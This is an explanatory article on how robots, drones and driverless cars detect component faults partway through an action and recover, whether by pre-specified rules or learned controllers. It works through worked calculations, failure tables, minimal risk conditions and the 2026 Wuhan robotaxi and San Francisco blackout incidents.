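# Pre-specified and learned recovery when a control system fails partway through an action

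## Component failure in the middle of an action

Autonomous machines sometimes lose a motor, a sensor or a piece of software while they are moving, and their designers must decide beforehand what should happen next. For example, a robot arm may be halfway through placing a plate in a drawer when the motor in one joint stalls. The controller keeps commanding that joint as if it were working, the other joints keep moving, and the hand drifts off its path, still holding the plate. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, describes the usual practice as halting the robot, which is safe but a problem where repair is slow or the robot is hard to reach.

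A fault is a defect in a component, such as the stalled motor. A failure is the loss of a function that the system needs, here the ability to carry the plate to the drawer. Faults often cause failures, though an arm with more joints than the task requires may lose a motor and still finish. In pre-specified recovery, engineers write down the response to a fault before deployment, as rules, a manoeuvre or a designed controller. In learned recovery, the response comes from a controller that they trained on data or by trial and error. The practical question is which of the two to trust for each part of the work.

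### The feedback loop, and where a fault enters it

A control system runs in a loop. Sensors measure the machine, a controller compares the measurements with what the task calls for and computes commands, actuators (motors, brakes, rotors) turn the commands into forces, and the machine moves. Then the sensors measure again. Engineers often write one turn of the loop as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and u(t) is the list of commands. The matrix A describes how the state would change without any commands, and B describes how much each command changes it. Real arms and aircraft follow more complicated laws, so the linear form is an approximation around some operating point. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, derives this approximation for a quadcopter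 close to hover.

A single frictionless joint makes the symbols concrete. Let θ be its angle, v its speed and u the commanded acceleration, with ten control steps a second:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 v(t) + 0.005 u(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 u(t)

The numbers in front of θ and v make up A, and those in front of u make up B. If the joint starts from rest, a command of 1 radian per second squared, held for one second, brings it to 1 radian per second and turns it by half a radian, or about 29 degrees.

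An actuator fault changes the matrix B. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) models this by replacing B u(t) with B G u(t), where G has one entry for each actuator. The entry is 1 if the actuator is healthy and at least 0 but less than 1 if it is faulty. A motor that keeps 40 percent of its strength has the entry 0.4, and the same one-second command turns the joint by only 0.2 radians. If the entry is 0, the motor has no effect and the joint coasts at the speed it had. The jammed joint in the plate example changes A as well as B, because the jam also forces the speed to zero.

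A sensor fault changes the measurements the controller receives but not the machine itself. The healthy measurement is y(t) = C x(t), where C selects the quantities the sensors cover, and a fault adds an error f(t) to it. Suppose an angle sensor reads 0.1 radians too high. The controller drives the reading to its target, which leaves the joint 0.1 radians short. On an arm that reaches 0.8 metres from that joint, the hand is 8 centimetres out of place, but the controller calculates an error of zero.

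Engineers can also write an actuator fault as an added term. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) does this even for a motor that has lost strength, and reserves multiplied terms for changes in properties such as gains and time constants. The algebra permits either form, since B G u equals B u plus B(G − I)u, where I is the value of G for healthy actuators. But when written as an added term, the fault of a motor at 40 percent strength is −0.6 times the command, so it varies as fast as the command. Wafi's fault estimator relies on the added term varying slowly, and its guaranteed error bound widens as that variation grows, so it suits a constant bias better than a weakened motor under rapidly changing commands.

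### The four jobs of recovery

Recovery consists of detecting the fault, diagnosing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. In the arm's case, the system detects a fault when a joint's measured motion no longer matches its command. It then diagnoses the fault by estimating which component has failed, how and how badly. Diagnosis matters because a stalled motor and a dead angle sensor can both make a joint appear not to follow its commands, but they require different responses. To choose a response, the system selects an end condition, which is the state it will try to reach, such as holding still or setting the plate down, and a way to reach it. The remaining components then have to make the movement.

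For faults that could be catastrophic, NASA's software engineering handbook calls for isolating the cause to the smallest region the design allows before starting recovery. How far the cause can be isolated depends on the sensors. Wafi gives a rank condition, which tests whether different faults affect the measurements differently. The matrix sizes imply that an estimator of this type cannot reconstruct more independent fault signals than there are measured outputs. The quadcopter model has four outputs (altitude and three angles), so the estimator can reconstruct at most four such signals.

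Any of the four jobs can be pre-specified or learned. The learned part is usually a policy, a function that maps what the machine observes to what it does next. Imitation learning fits a policy to recorded demonstrations, often of a person steering the robot, so that it reproduces what the demonstrator did in similar situations. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward at each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Wafi's learned controller, for example, earns 10 points for every step in which the quadcopter's heading error stays within a tolerance, and 1 point otherwise. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its training data come largely from robots in working order, so they hardly cover situations such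 as a stalled joint.

Most real designs combine pre-specified and learned parts. In Wafi's design, a pre-specified estimator continuously reconstructs the faults, and a fixed formula subtracts the estimates from the commands and sensor readings. Conventional controllers handle altitude, roll and pitch, and a reinforcement-learning policy handles only yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis. The policy is trained without faults. Detection, diagnosis and the choice of response are therefore pre-specified, and only part of the control that follows is learned. The evidence so far comes from simulation.

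In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) instead use learning for most of the recovery. One neural network, trained to recognise whether a joint is faulty and which one, summarises recent joint motion. A second network uses that summary to correct the output of an unchanged vision-language-action model. The researchers still specified parts of the recovery in advance. The corrections can change the hand's position but not its rotation or grip, and the training targets come from a rule that steers the hand back towards the fault-free path once it has strayed past a threshold.

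Jo and colleagues also ran a comparison that separates diagnosis from response. They told a conventional geometric method exactly which joint was locked, and had it recompute the joint movements at each step to bring the hand as close as possible to where the model was sending it. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, success averaged over the seven joints was 48.6 percent without the method and 46.8 percent with it, so knowing which joint was locked did not help this method. They attribute this to the method correcting each step separately, without regard to the history of the movement, so that the small remaining errors pull the arm away from the path the model was trained on. They tested only one such method, and a planner that reconsidered the whole movement might do better with the same information.

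### Momentum, load and states out of reach

A machine that detects a faulty motor before starting a task can remain at rest, but if the motor fails partway through, the machine is already moving and often holding something.

To start with speed, suppose the joint described above is turning at 1 radian per second and can brake at no more than 2 radians per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 0.25 radians. If the motor drops to 40 percent of its strength, that distance grows to 0.625 radians. With the drawer front 0.4 radians ahead, the arm could have stopped in time just before the fault but not just after it, although its position and speed are the same. The arm turns roughly another 0.1 radians for every tenth of a second the controller takes to react.

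Load also limits the choice. An arm without brakes sags when its motors lose power, and one that opens its hand drops the plate. A flying machine must support its own weight. Wafi's quadcopter has a mass of 0.468 kilograms, so it needs about 4.6 newtons of thrust to hover, and it falls if everything is switched off. A car in moving traffic still needs steering and brakes to reach a stable, stopped state, which the road-vehicle industry calls a minimal risk condition.

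A fault can also limit where the machine can go. The arm may be unable to get the plate into the drawer or back onto the counter if both movements depend on the stuck joint. For machines that must hold a steady output, *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy* (2013) requires that, for each combination of target value and fault considered, some constant command can keep the machine at the target. Whether that holds depends heavily on which part breaks. In the tests by Jo and colleagues, locking the second joint from the base, which mainly drives vertical motion, cut the success rate to zero, while locking the sixth left it at 87 percent.

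A recoverable state is one from which the remaining components can still reach an acceptable end condition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, defines safety to include avoiding physical harm, damage to objects, unrecoverable task states, and states in which it is no longer safe for the robot to continue on its own. Under this definition, an arm can have a safety problem before it hits anything.

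Another experiment by Jo and colleagues provides the best evidence that time spent in a fault is itself harmful. They locked a joint for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue with a healthy arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task. They attribute this to the arm having moved too far from the situations in the training data. Objects knocked out of place could account for some of the drop, and a controller that replans from the arm's current position might be less affected. Still, repairing the joint did not undo the fault's effects, and a recovery that begins late starts from a worse state than one that begins early.

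A fault can also lower success without reducing the arm's reach. When Jo and colleagues raised the friction in one joint at a time 150-fold, the arm could still reach every position it could before, but average success fell from 96.6 to 61.4 percent. The policy was sending commands suited to an arm that moved differently.

### Passive and active fault tolerance

Control engineers distinguish two ways of coping with component failure. In passive fault tolerance, one fixed controller tolerates a set of faults chosen in advance, without diagnosing which one has occurred. In active fault tolerance, the system diagnoses the fault and then reconfigures the controller to suit it.

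The speed of the single joint shows what each involves. Let the controller command an acceleration of k times the speed error, the gap between the wanted speed and the actual one. If g is the share of its strength that the motor retains, each step multiplies the error by

1 − 0.1 g k

With k = 5 and a healthy motor, the factor is 0.5, so the error halves every step. At g = 0.4 the factor is 0.8. The same controller still works, which is called passive tolerance, but it needs 11 steps to cut the error to a tenth, where the healthy joint needs 4. At g = 0 the factor is 1 whatever the value of k, so the error never shrinks, and either the other joints must take over or the task must end. For a machine with many actuators, the designer has the same problem in matrix form and looks for a single set of gains K that makes deviations die out under A − B G K for every G in the chosen set.

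An active design would estimate that g has fallen to 0.4 and raise k to 12.5, which restores the factor of 0.5. But a wrong estimate can destabilise a healthy machine. If the estimator gives g = 0.2 for a healthy motor, the controller raises k to 25 and the factor becomes −1.5, so the speed error changes sign and grows by half at every step. Raising k also cannot make a weak motor stronger, and the formula no longer holds once the commands exceed what the motor can deliver.

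Reconfiguration sometimes means reducing the commands sent to a degraded actuator so that it does not hit its limits. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), on power electronics, describes a conventional active scheme that does this after a diagnosis module detects the degradation. The module may use a bank of Kalman filters (algorithms that estimate a system's state from noisy measurements). *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) instead uses a passive design for a hybrid aircraft in transition flight. It notes that earlier active designs for such aircraft depended on a diagnosis module and left open how well they would handle errors in the model.

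The distinction between passive and active systems is separate from the one between pre-specified and learned recovery, and learned controllers are not always clearly passive or active. A policy whose parameters stay fixed after training on many faults resembles a passive system because it is a single controller. If it also takes in the last second or so of commands and movements, as Jo and colleagues' correction network does, its output can change with the fault much as an active system's would. The diagnosis then happens somewhere inside the network, so engineers have no separate module to test if they want to check it.

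## Listing the failures and choosing where recovery should end

Designers begin by listing what can fail, usually in a table with one row for each combination of component, fault type, severity and phase of the action. They include the phase because the right response depends on what the machine is doing. If a wrist joint jams while the empty hand is returning to its rest position, the arm can simply stop, but if the hand is inside a drawer, stopping leaves the arm stuck there.

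### Building the failure table

For an arm that puts a plate in a drawer, the designers might divide the task into ten phases: reaching for the plate, gripping it, lifting it, turning towards the drawer, lining up, entering, lowering the plate, letting go, withdrawing and returning to rest. They might then consider four types of fault in each joint, namely a weak motor, a jam, extra friction and an angle sensor that reads wrong, with three severities each. A weak motor could keep 75, 40 or 0 percent of its strength. A jam has no obvious degrees, so the designers could grade it by duration: half a second, five seconds or permanent. With seven joints, the number of single faults is

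7 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 840

Two joints can also fail together. Seven joints form 21 pairs, and each joint in a pair can have any of 12 faults (four types at three severities). If both faults occur in the same phase, the count is

21 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 30,240

If each fault can begin in any phase, the count rises to 302,400. No team can write or test that many separate responses, so engineers merge rows that need the same response. For example, while the hand is empty and far from any obstacle, the system can respond to almost every fault by braking and staying put.

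They can also drop rows for failures that are unlikely enough. Suppose each joint fails in one task out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, some pair of joints fails together in about one task out of 480 million. But if two joints share a power supply that fails in one task out of a million, a double failure is nearly 500 times as likely, so a shared cause like this needs its own row.

The joints are only part of the machine. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a driverless car might have to abandon a trip, including sensor and software faults, a lost radio link, sudden ice, and passengers who interfere with the controls. One group consists of events the designers did not consider. Nobody can write a specific row for those, so the table needs a default response to failures the system cannot identify.

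### Choosing among five end conditions

Stopping suits a machine that stays put without power and isn't in anyone's way. An arm without brakes that is carrying something needs to hold still instead, with its motors on. Backing out works when the way in was clear and the joints that made the movement still work. Finishing in a degraded way, for instance more slowly, makes sense when the goal is also the safest place for the load. Handing over to a person takes time, so the machine needs one of the other end conditions while it waits.

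Some rows for the plate task might look like this:

| Fault | Phase | End condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist jams permanently | Returning empty | Stop | The arm has nothing to drop, and its path is clear |
| Shoulder motor keeps 75 percent of its strength | Turning towards the drawer | Finish slowly | The motor can still carry the plate |
| Elbow sensor has a constant error | Lining up with the drawer | Hold still | The error misplaces the hand but does not make it drift |
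| Wrist friction rises | Entering the drawer | Back out | The arm can retrace a path it has just found clear |
| Elbow jams permanently | Lowering the plate | Hold still, then hand over | The arm may be unable to move further in or back out |

The choice of where recovery should end should account for people outside the task and how long help will take. Holding a plate still for ten seconds is easy, but holding it for an hour may overheat the motor.

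### Checking that the machine can get there

An end condition is useful only if the remaining actuators can reach it and keep the machine there. Suppose the arm is stretched out horizontally. It weighs 4 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.4 metres from the shoulder, and holds a half-kilogram plate 0.8 metres out. Gravity then turns the shoulder with a torque of

9.81 × (4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 19.6 newton-metres

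A healthy motor that can deliver 40 newton-metres holds this load easily. At 40 percent strength, the motor can deliver only 16, and the arm sags. The motor can support the load once the arm points about 36 degrees below horizontal, where gravity has less leverage, but the hand is then nearly half a metre lower. If a counter is in between, holding still is the wrong entry for this failure. Letting go of the plate would reduce the torque needed to 15.7 newton-metres, which leaves almost no margin.

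Speed needs a similar check. With its motor at 40 percent strength, the joint in the earlier example can brake at only 0.8 radians per second squared. If the drawer front is again 0.4 radians ahead and the controller takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the joint's speed v must satisfy

0.2 v + v² / 1.6 ≤ 0.4

which gives a limit of about 0.65 radians per second. The designers can cap the normal speed at that value whenever the arm approaches the drawer. Every healthy run then takes longer, but a stop remains possible after this fault.

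The general check works backwards from the end condition. Let S₀ be the set of acceptable end states in which the damaged machine can remain. Then S₁ contains every permitted state from which some available command leads into S₀ in one step, S₂ contains those from which a command leads into S₁, and so on. In the actuator-fault model used earlier, a permitted state x belongs to the next set if some command u within the actuators' limits puts A x + B G u in the current set. A row passes if every state the machine could be in when the response begins belongs to one of these sets.

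The amount of computation this takes grows quickly. Seven joint angles and seven speeds make 14 numbers, and a grid with ten values for each has 100 trillion points. Designers therefore use approximations that err on the side of declaring a state unrecoverable, or they simulate a sample of states and accept that they may miss some.

The choice of end condition also affects what hardware a machine needs. A car that must keep driving after a fault needs more working equipment than one that only has to stop. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, use this difference in a design method for driverless cars. They score each sensor's contribution to a function between 0 and 1, and combine two scores p and q as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If a camera scores 0.7 and a radar 0.6, together they score 0.88. Losing the camera leaves 0.6, or 68 percent of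 the original capability. That would fail a requirement of 80 percent for continued driving but meet one of 50 percent for stopping.

The weakest part of the car sets the overall score, so good sensors cannot compensate for failed brakes. A separate test covers direction, because a car may keep most of its sensing but be unable to see the side where it needs to pull over. Ferreira and Fallahi tried the method only on a synthetic design. The scores leave out the car's speed and position, so designers would still have to calculate whether the car can reach the roadside.

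### Why a minimal risk condition need not be safe

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a minimal risk condition in its standard J3016 as a "stable, stopped condition". A user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to this condition after taking over from normal driving, to make a crash less likely when the trip "cannot or should not be continued".

The definition sets no upper limit on the risk that remains. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this definition with that of a safe state, which an established taxonomy of fault tolerance defines as one without unreasonable risk. For a car in a tunnel with no shoulder, even the least risky option may be too dangerous to accept.

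Usage also varies. According to the same paper, J3016 gives stopping in the lane as an example of failure mitigation, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin follow an ISO standard that covers both in-lane and roadside stops. Readers therefore can't tell where a car stopped just from the claim that it "reached a minimal risk condition".

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests what happens behind a car that stops in its lane. In remote driving, a person steers the car over a radio link, and a common response to losing the link is to brake to a standstill. The researchers picked out pairs of vehicles, one clearly following the other, from drone recordings of traffic on a straight city road. They used the positions and speeds in each video frame of a pair to start one simulation, about 186,000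 in all. In every simulation, the front vehicle lost its connection and braked at once, and the driver behind responded after a fixed reaction time.

In one version of the model, the second driver braked at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared after the delay. In the other, the driver followed the intelligent driver model, a standard traffic simulation model that adjusts braking to the gap and so often brakes more gently. The figures below are the percentages of start scenes that ended in a rear-end collision.

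| Reaction time | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s²: constant braking behind | Same: intelligent driver model behind | Front car brakes half as hard: constant braking behind | Same: intelligent driver model behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8.06 | 8.74 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1.5 s | 27.44 | 46.65 | 6.24 | 7.19 |
| 2.0 s | 49.04 | 73.09 | 19.12 | 34.96 |
| 2.5 s | 65.13 | 86.09 | 37.44 | 82.63 |

If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide exactly when the gap, measured in seconds, is shorter than the reaction time. The 49 percent at two seconds in the first column of results therefore means that roughly half the scenes had a gap of under two seconds. People follow each other that closely every day, usually without harm, because they can see why the car ahead might brake, but they get no such warning before a radio link is lost.

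The percentages are not crash rates because, as Brettin and colleagues point out, consecutive frames show the same pair of vehicles, and the simulation does not model how often links fail or how often another vehicle is close behind. It also leaves out steering and automatic emergency braking in the following car, either of which could prevent some of the collisions. The study does show that designers need to include the traffic behind the vehicle in the failure table.

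Gentler braking lowers the rate of rear-end collisions but raises the risk of hitting something ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, halving the deceleration lengthens the stopping distance from about 28 to 57 metres, and a car without a driver may leave its lane or hit something before it stops.

### Two fleets that stopped in traffic

A stopped fleet creates problems that a single stopped car does not. Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 about driverless taxis standing in the middle of the road. More than 100 cars operated by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, had stopped because of what police called a system malfunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. The police reported no injuries. Some passengers could open the doors but stayed inside because they were in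 the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides.

HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong report, describes a passenger who was stuck between fast-moving trucks and could not reach anyone with the emergency button. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, where he still had no safe way to leave the road. The car could evidently move by then, but it is unclear whether it could have reached the shoulder when it first stopped. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, from Taiwan, also reports several rear-end collisions.

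Accounts disagree about the cause. A July column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were as a pre-specified response. NOWnews, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says that a preliminary inquiry found that Baidu engineers had told moving cars to stop so that the engineers could collect data. A lost link calls for a better onboard response, while a mistaken command calls for limits on what engineers can send to cars in traffic.

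City officials promised to publish their findings, and NOWnews reported that the final report was due by the end of May. Service resumed in parts of Wuhan in August, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require cars to use their own systems to handle an unstable link or failed remote assistance.

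In San Francisco, the original failure was outside the cars. A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of the city and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The Cyprus Mail quotes Waymo as saying its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service and resumed it a day later.

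Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need one minute per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. At 500 requests an hour, most cars wait only briefly. At 900, the queue grows by 300 every hour, and after the first hour a newly stopped car waits half an hour. Any row that ends in a handover therefore needs enough people for the worst event that could affect the whole fleet. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued after the blackout for mandatory backup remote operations. Waymo's own remedy was to reduce the number of requests by giving the cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

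California's two robotaxi regulators said later that month that they were looking into the incident. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of publicly documented incidents, concludes that driverless cars also need to recognise human authority and follow instructions from people on the scene. A police officer could then wave a stopped car out of the way if it could still drive.

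### Leaving a minimal risk condition

After a fully automated car has stopped in a minimal risk condition, European Union rules allow it to leave that condition only once its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for how the car should then rejoin traffic, and none for moving a car whose fault remains. They studied privately owned cars and expect a remote operator to decide whether such a car stays put, rejoins traffic or limps to a better place.

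There is a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. But the radio link could fail during the move, the damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who had been steering around it might not expect it to pull away. Moving can also injure someone close to the car, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. If the car is on the hard shoulder, it may be safer waiting there, even once repaired, than accelerating from a standstill into fast traffic.

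To explore such decisions, Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. For five of their reasons for a car to stop, they drew trees of yes-or-no questions leading to different outcomes. In most cases the car could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving, breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. The branches have no probabilities, so designers can use the trees to find situations they overlooked but not to rank them by risk.

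In some branches, staying put and moving are both unacceptably dangerous for the operator to choose. Kröger and Brettin suggest that cars should perhaps drive only where they can stop at an acceptable risk. Brettin, Salem and colleagues similarly propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the radio link. Like the speed cap on the arm, these limits restrict working machines so that a safe option remains if they fail, and they could rule out many roads that have no shoulder. Kröger and Brettin also consider letting the car drive somewhat further to a better stopping place, which requires more of its equipment to keep working after the fault.

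### Machines with no safe stop

A fixed-wing aircraft that loses its only engine can glide but cannot stop in the air to wait for help, so its options depend on altitude. If it travels ten metres forward for every metre it descends, it can cover at most 3 kilometres from a height of 300 metres in still air. Its failure table therefore needs a landing site for each phase of the flight, and just after take-off there may be very few within reach.

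A quadcopter cannot glide. To hover, Wafi's model needs about 1.15 newtons of thrust from each of its four rotors. If one rotor fails completely, the opposite one must also stop, or the aircraft tips over. The remaining two must then deliver about 2.3 newtons each. Both turn in the same direction, so their torques don't cancel and the aircraft spins. Recovery can no longer end with the aircraft holding a heading, but it may end in a spinning descent if the two motors are strong enough and the controller can handle the rotation.

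Balancing robots have a similar problem on the ground, since an emergency stop that cuts the power makes them fall. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, which was still a draft in 2025. Possible end conditions include crouching, kneeling and falling away from people, all of which require some joints to stay powered until the robot is down.

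The time available is short. A rigid robot with its mass one metre above its feet falls like an upside-down pendulum. Starting at rest with a lean of θ₀, it leans after t seconds by about

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / 0.32)

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows exponentially. A lean of 2 degrees becomes 20 degrees in just under one second. If the robot needs 0.7 seconds to lower itself, it has about a quarter of a second to detect the fault and choose a response.

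## Detecting a fault in time to act on it

The falling robot has a quarter of a second to both detect the fault and choose a response. A system usually detects a fault by comparing its sensor readings with those expected from a healthy machine. Engineers call the difference a residual. Noise makes the residual nonzero even when nothing is wrong, so designers must decide how large it has to be, and how long it has to last, before the system reacts.

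### The residual test

For the single joint used earlier, the monitor first predicts the next speed from the last measured speed and the command:

predicted v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 u(t)

It then subtracts this prediction from the speed it measures one step later to get the residual. With a command of 1 radian per second squared, a healthy joint gains 0.1 radians per second in a step. If the motor has dropped to 40 percent of its strength, the joint gains only 0.04, and the residual is −0.06.

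Suppose that noise alone makes the residual independent from one step to the next and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 radians per second. The monitor compares the residual's absolute value with a threshold. It can also require persistence, meaning that the absolute value must exceed the threshold for several steps in a row before the alarm goes off.

| Threshold (rad/s) | Steps in a row | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the weak motor |
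|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 2 seconds | 0.1 s |
| 0.04 | 3 | 19 minutes | 0.4 s |
| 0.04 | 5 | 6 days | 0.9 s |
| 0.06 | 1 | 37 seconds | 0.2 s |
| 0.06 | 3 | 59 days | 1.4 s |

Noise exceeds the higher threshold in 0.27 percent of steps, but at ten steps a second that means a false alarm about every 37 seconds. Requiring three such steps in a row makes false alarms extremely rare but delays detection. The weak motor's average residual equals the threshold, 0.06, so only about half the steps exceed it, and a run of three takes 14 steps on average. Severe faults are much easier to detect. If the joint jams while turning at 1 radian per second, within one step the residual is at least 50 times the size of the noise.

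In real residuals, noise often lasts for several steps, so persistence removes fewer false alarms than in the table. It also doesn't prevent false alarms caused by a wrong model. If the prediction leaves out the weight of the plate, the residual stays large for as long as the arm holds the plate. Some faults also stay hidden until the machine uses the faulty part. A weak motor changes the speed only when the controller commands force, so the residual is zero while this frictionless joint coasts. The fault may first show when the arm tries to brake. Designers can guard against this by commanding a small test movement before the arm enters a tight space.

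### The time budget

Detection, decision and actuation together must take less time than the machine stays in a recoverable state:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(recoverable)

Suppose a joint is 0.4 radians from the drawer front, turning at 0.3 radians per second and speeding up on a command of 1 radian per second squared, when its motor drops to 40 percent of its normal output. The joint now gains speed at only 0.4 radians per second squared and can brake at no more than 0.8. After t seconds it has turned 0.3 t + 0.2 t² radians and needs another (0.3 + 0.4 t)² / 1.6 to stop. These distances add up to 0.4 radians at t = 0.56 seconds, so the controller has 0.56 seconds to detect the fault and start braking.

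If the decision takes 0.1 seconds and the motor needs 0.05 seconds to build up braking force, about four steps remain for detection. None of the settings in the table is good enough. The strictest one detects the weak motor within four steps only 19 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 raises this to 69 percent but causes a false alarm every 19 minutes. An alarm after a single step above 0.06 detects the fault 94 percent of the time, but healthy joints set it off every 37 seconds.

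Reducing measurement noise helps more than tuning the monitor. If the designers halve the noise, they can set the threshold at 0.03, still require three steps in a row, and keep false alarms 59 days apart. The monitor then detects the fault within four steps more than 99 percent of the time. If they can't reduce the noise, they can lower the approach speed, which leaves more time to detect the fault and act on it.

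### Detectors for cameras, drones and manipulation

A short equation can predict a joint's speed, but not a camera image of a runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a learned network with a fixed residual test. The network learns to find the runway's four corners in the image and to output a standard deviation for each coordinate. A program computes the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then projects the corners' known locations back into the image from that viewpoint. It subtracts these projections from the network's corner estimates, scales the differences by the standard deviations, squares them and adds them up.

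Four corners give eight coordinates, and estimating the aircraft's position and orientation uses six, leaving two independent checks. If the network's errors match its stated uncertainties, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The threshold for a false-alarm rate α is −2 ln α, or 13.8 for one false alarm in 1,000 images. The network processes 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. At 30 images a second, testing each image separately would raise a false alarm every 33 seconds on average if errors were independent between images.

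In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true location. Valentin and colleagues imposed an error of that size on all their validation images, and the resulting sums were clearly different from the normal ones. They give no detection rate, and smaller errors would be harder to distinguish. The test also misses errors that are consistent with each other. If all four corners are shifted to where they would appear from a different position, the program computes that wrong position and finds almost no residual.

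The uncertainties need to be accurate. The network was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest enlarging its standard deviations by about 20 percent. The threshold of 13.8 gives about eight false alarms in 1,000 images instead of one if real errors are 20 percent larger than stated and the standard deviations are left uncorrected.

Wafi's drone fault estimator adds a fixed multiple of the residual to its estimate of the fault at every step, so the estimate keeps changing until the predictions match the measurements. It is not learned and has no threshold. At the slowest rate Wafi chose for a simulation with changing faults, each step leaves 75 percent of the previous error, so eleven steps remove over 95 percent of the error if the fault is constant. If the fault instead grows by δ each step, the estimate lags by δ / (1 − 0.75), or 4δ.

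In that simulation, the estimates closely followed two oscillating actuator faults despite disturbances. But a gust of wind enters the error equation the same way as a change in the fault, so part of the gust can appear in the estimate as a fault. Because the correction always runs, these errors also reach the motors of a healthy drone.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, to detect failures in robot manipulation. They created over 36,000 examples, about 31,000 of them for training, partly by turning recordings of successful tasks into failures. In simulation, for instance, they kept the gripper from closing, and for recordings of real robots they changed the written instruction so it no longer matched the images. The model receives the instruction for a subtask and images from before and after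 it, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It judged execution correctly in 77 to 86 percent of cases on three real-world test sets not used in training.

On test sets that label the kind of failure, Guardian detected 76 percent of failed executions and wrongly flagged 9 percent of successful ones. It detected 96 percent of failures in which nothing had changed, but 61 percent of those in which the object ended up in the wrong place or state. These are task errors, so a stalled joint might show up as a lack of progress, but the verdict would not identify the joint.

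Each Guardian check takes 4.3 seconds on a data-centre processor, or 0.68 seconds without the written reasoning, and can start only after the subtask ends. Guardian therefore can't stop an arm within half a second, but it could keep a robot from moving on to the drawer with an empty hand.

### Most alarms come from healthy machines

Component faults are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot has one fault per 10,000 hours and each action takes a minute, which makes one fault in 600,000 actions. The detector catches 99 percent of faults and raises one false alarm per 10,000 actions. Over 600,000 actions it raises 0.99 true alarms on average and 60 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

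0.99 / (0.99 + 60) = 1.6 percent

One false alarm per 10,000 actions is already hard to achieve. The strictest setting in the table above, with 59 days between false alarms, gives one per about 85,000 actions for a single joint. For seven joints, the rate rises to one per about 12,000.

The recovery will therefore run about 60 times on a healthy machine for every time it is needed. It is worth having only if a needless recovery does less than about a sixtieth of the harm that a necessary one prevents. Pausing an arm that holds a plate easily meets this test. Stopping a car in a motorway lane may not, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after its software had misclassified the collision. Designers can reduce the harm from needless recoveries by responding in stages. The machine slows down at the first large residual, which also gives it more time, and only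 begins a hard-to-reverse manoeuvre if the residual persists.

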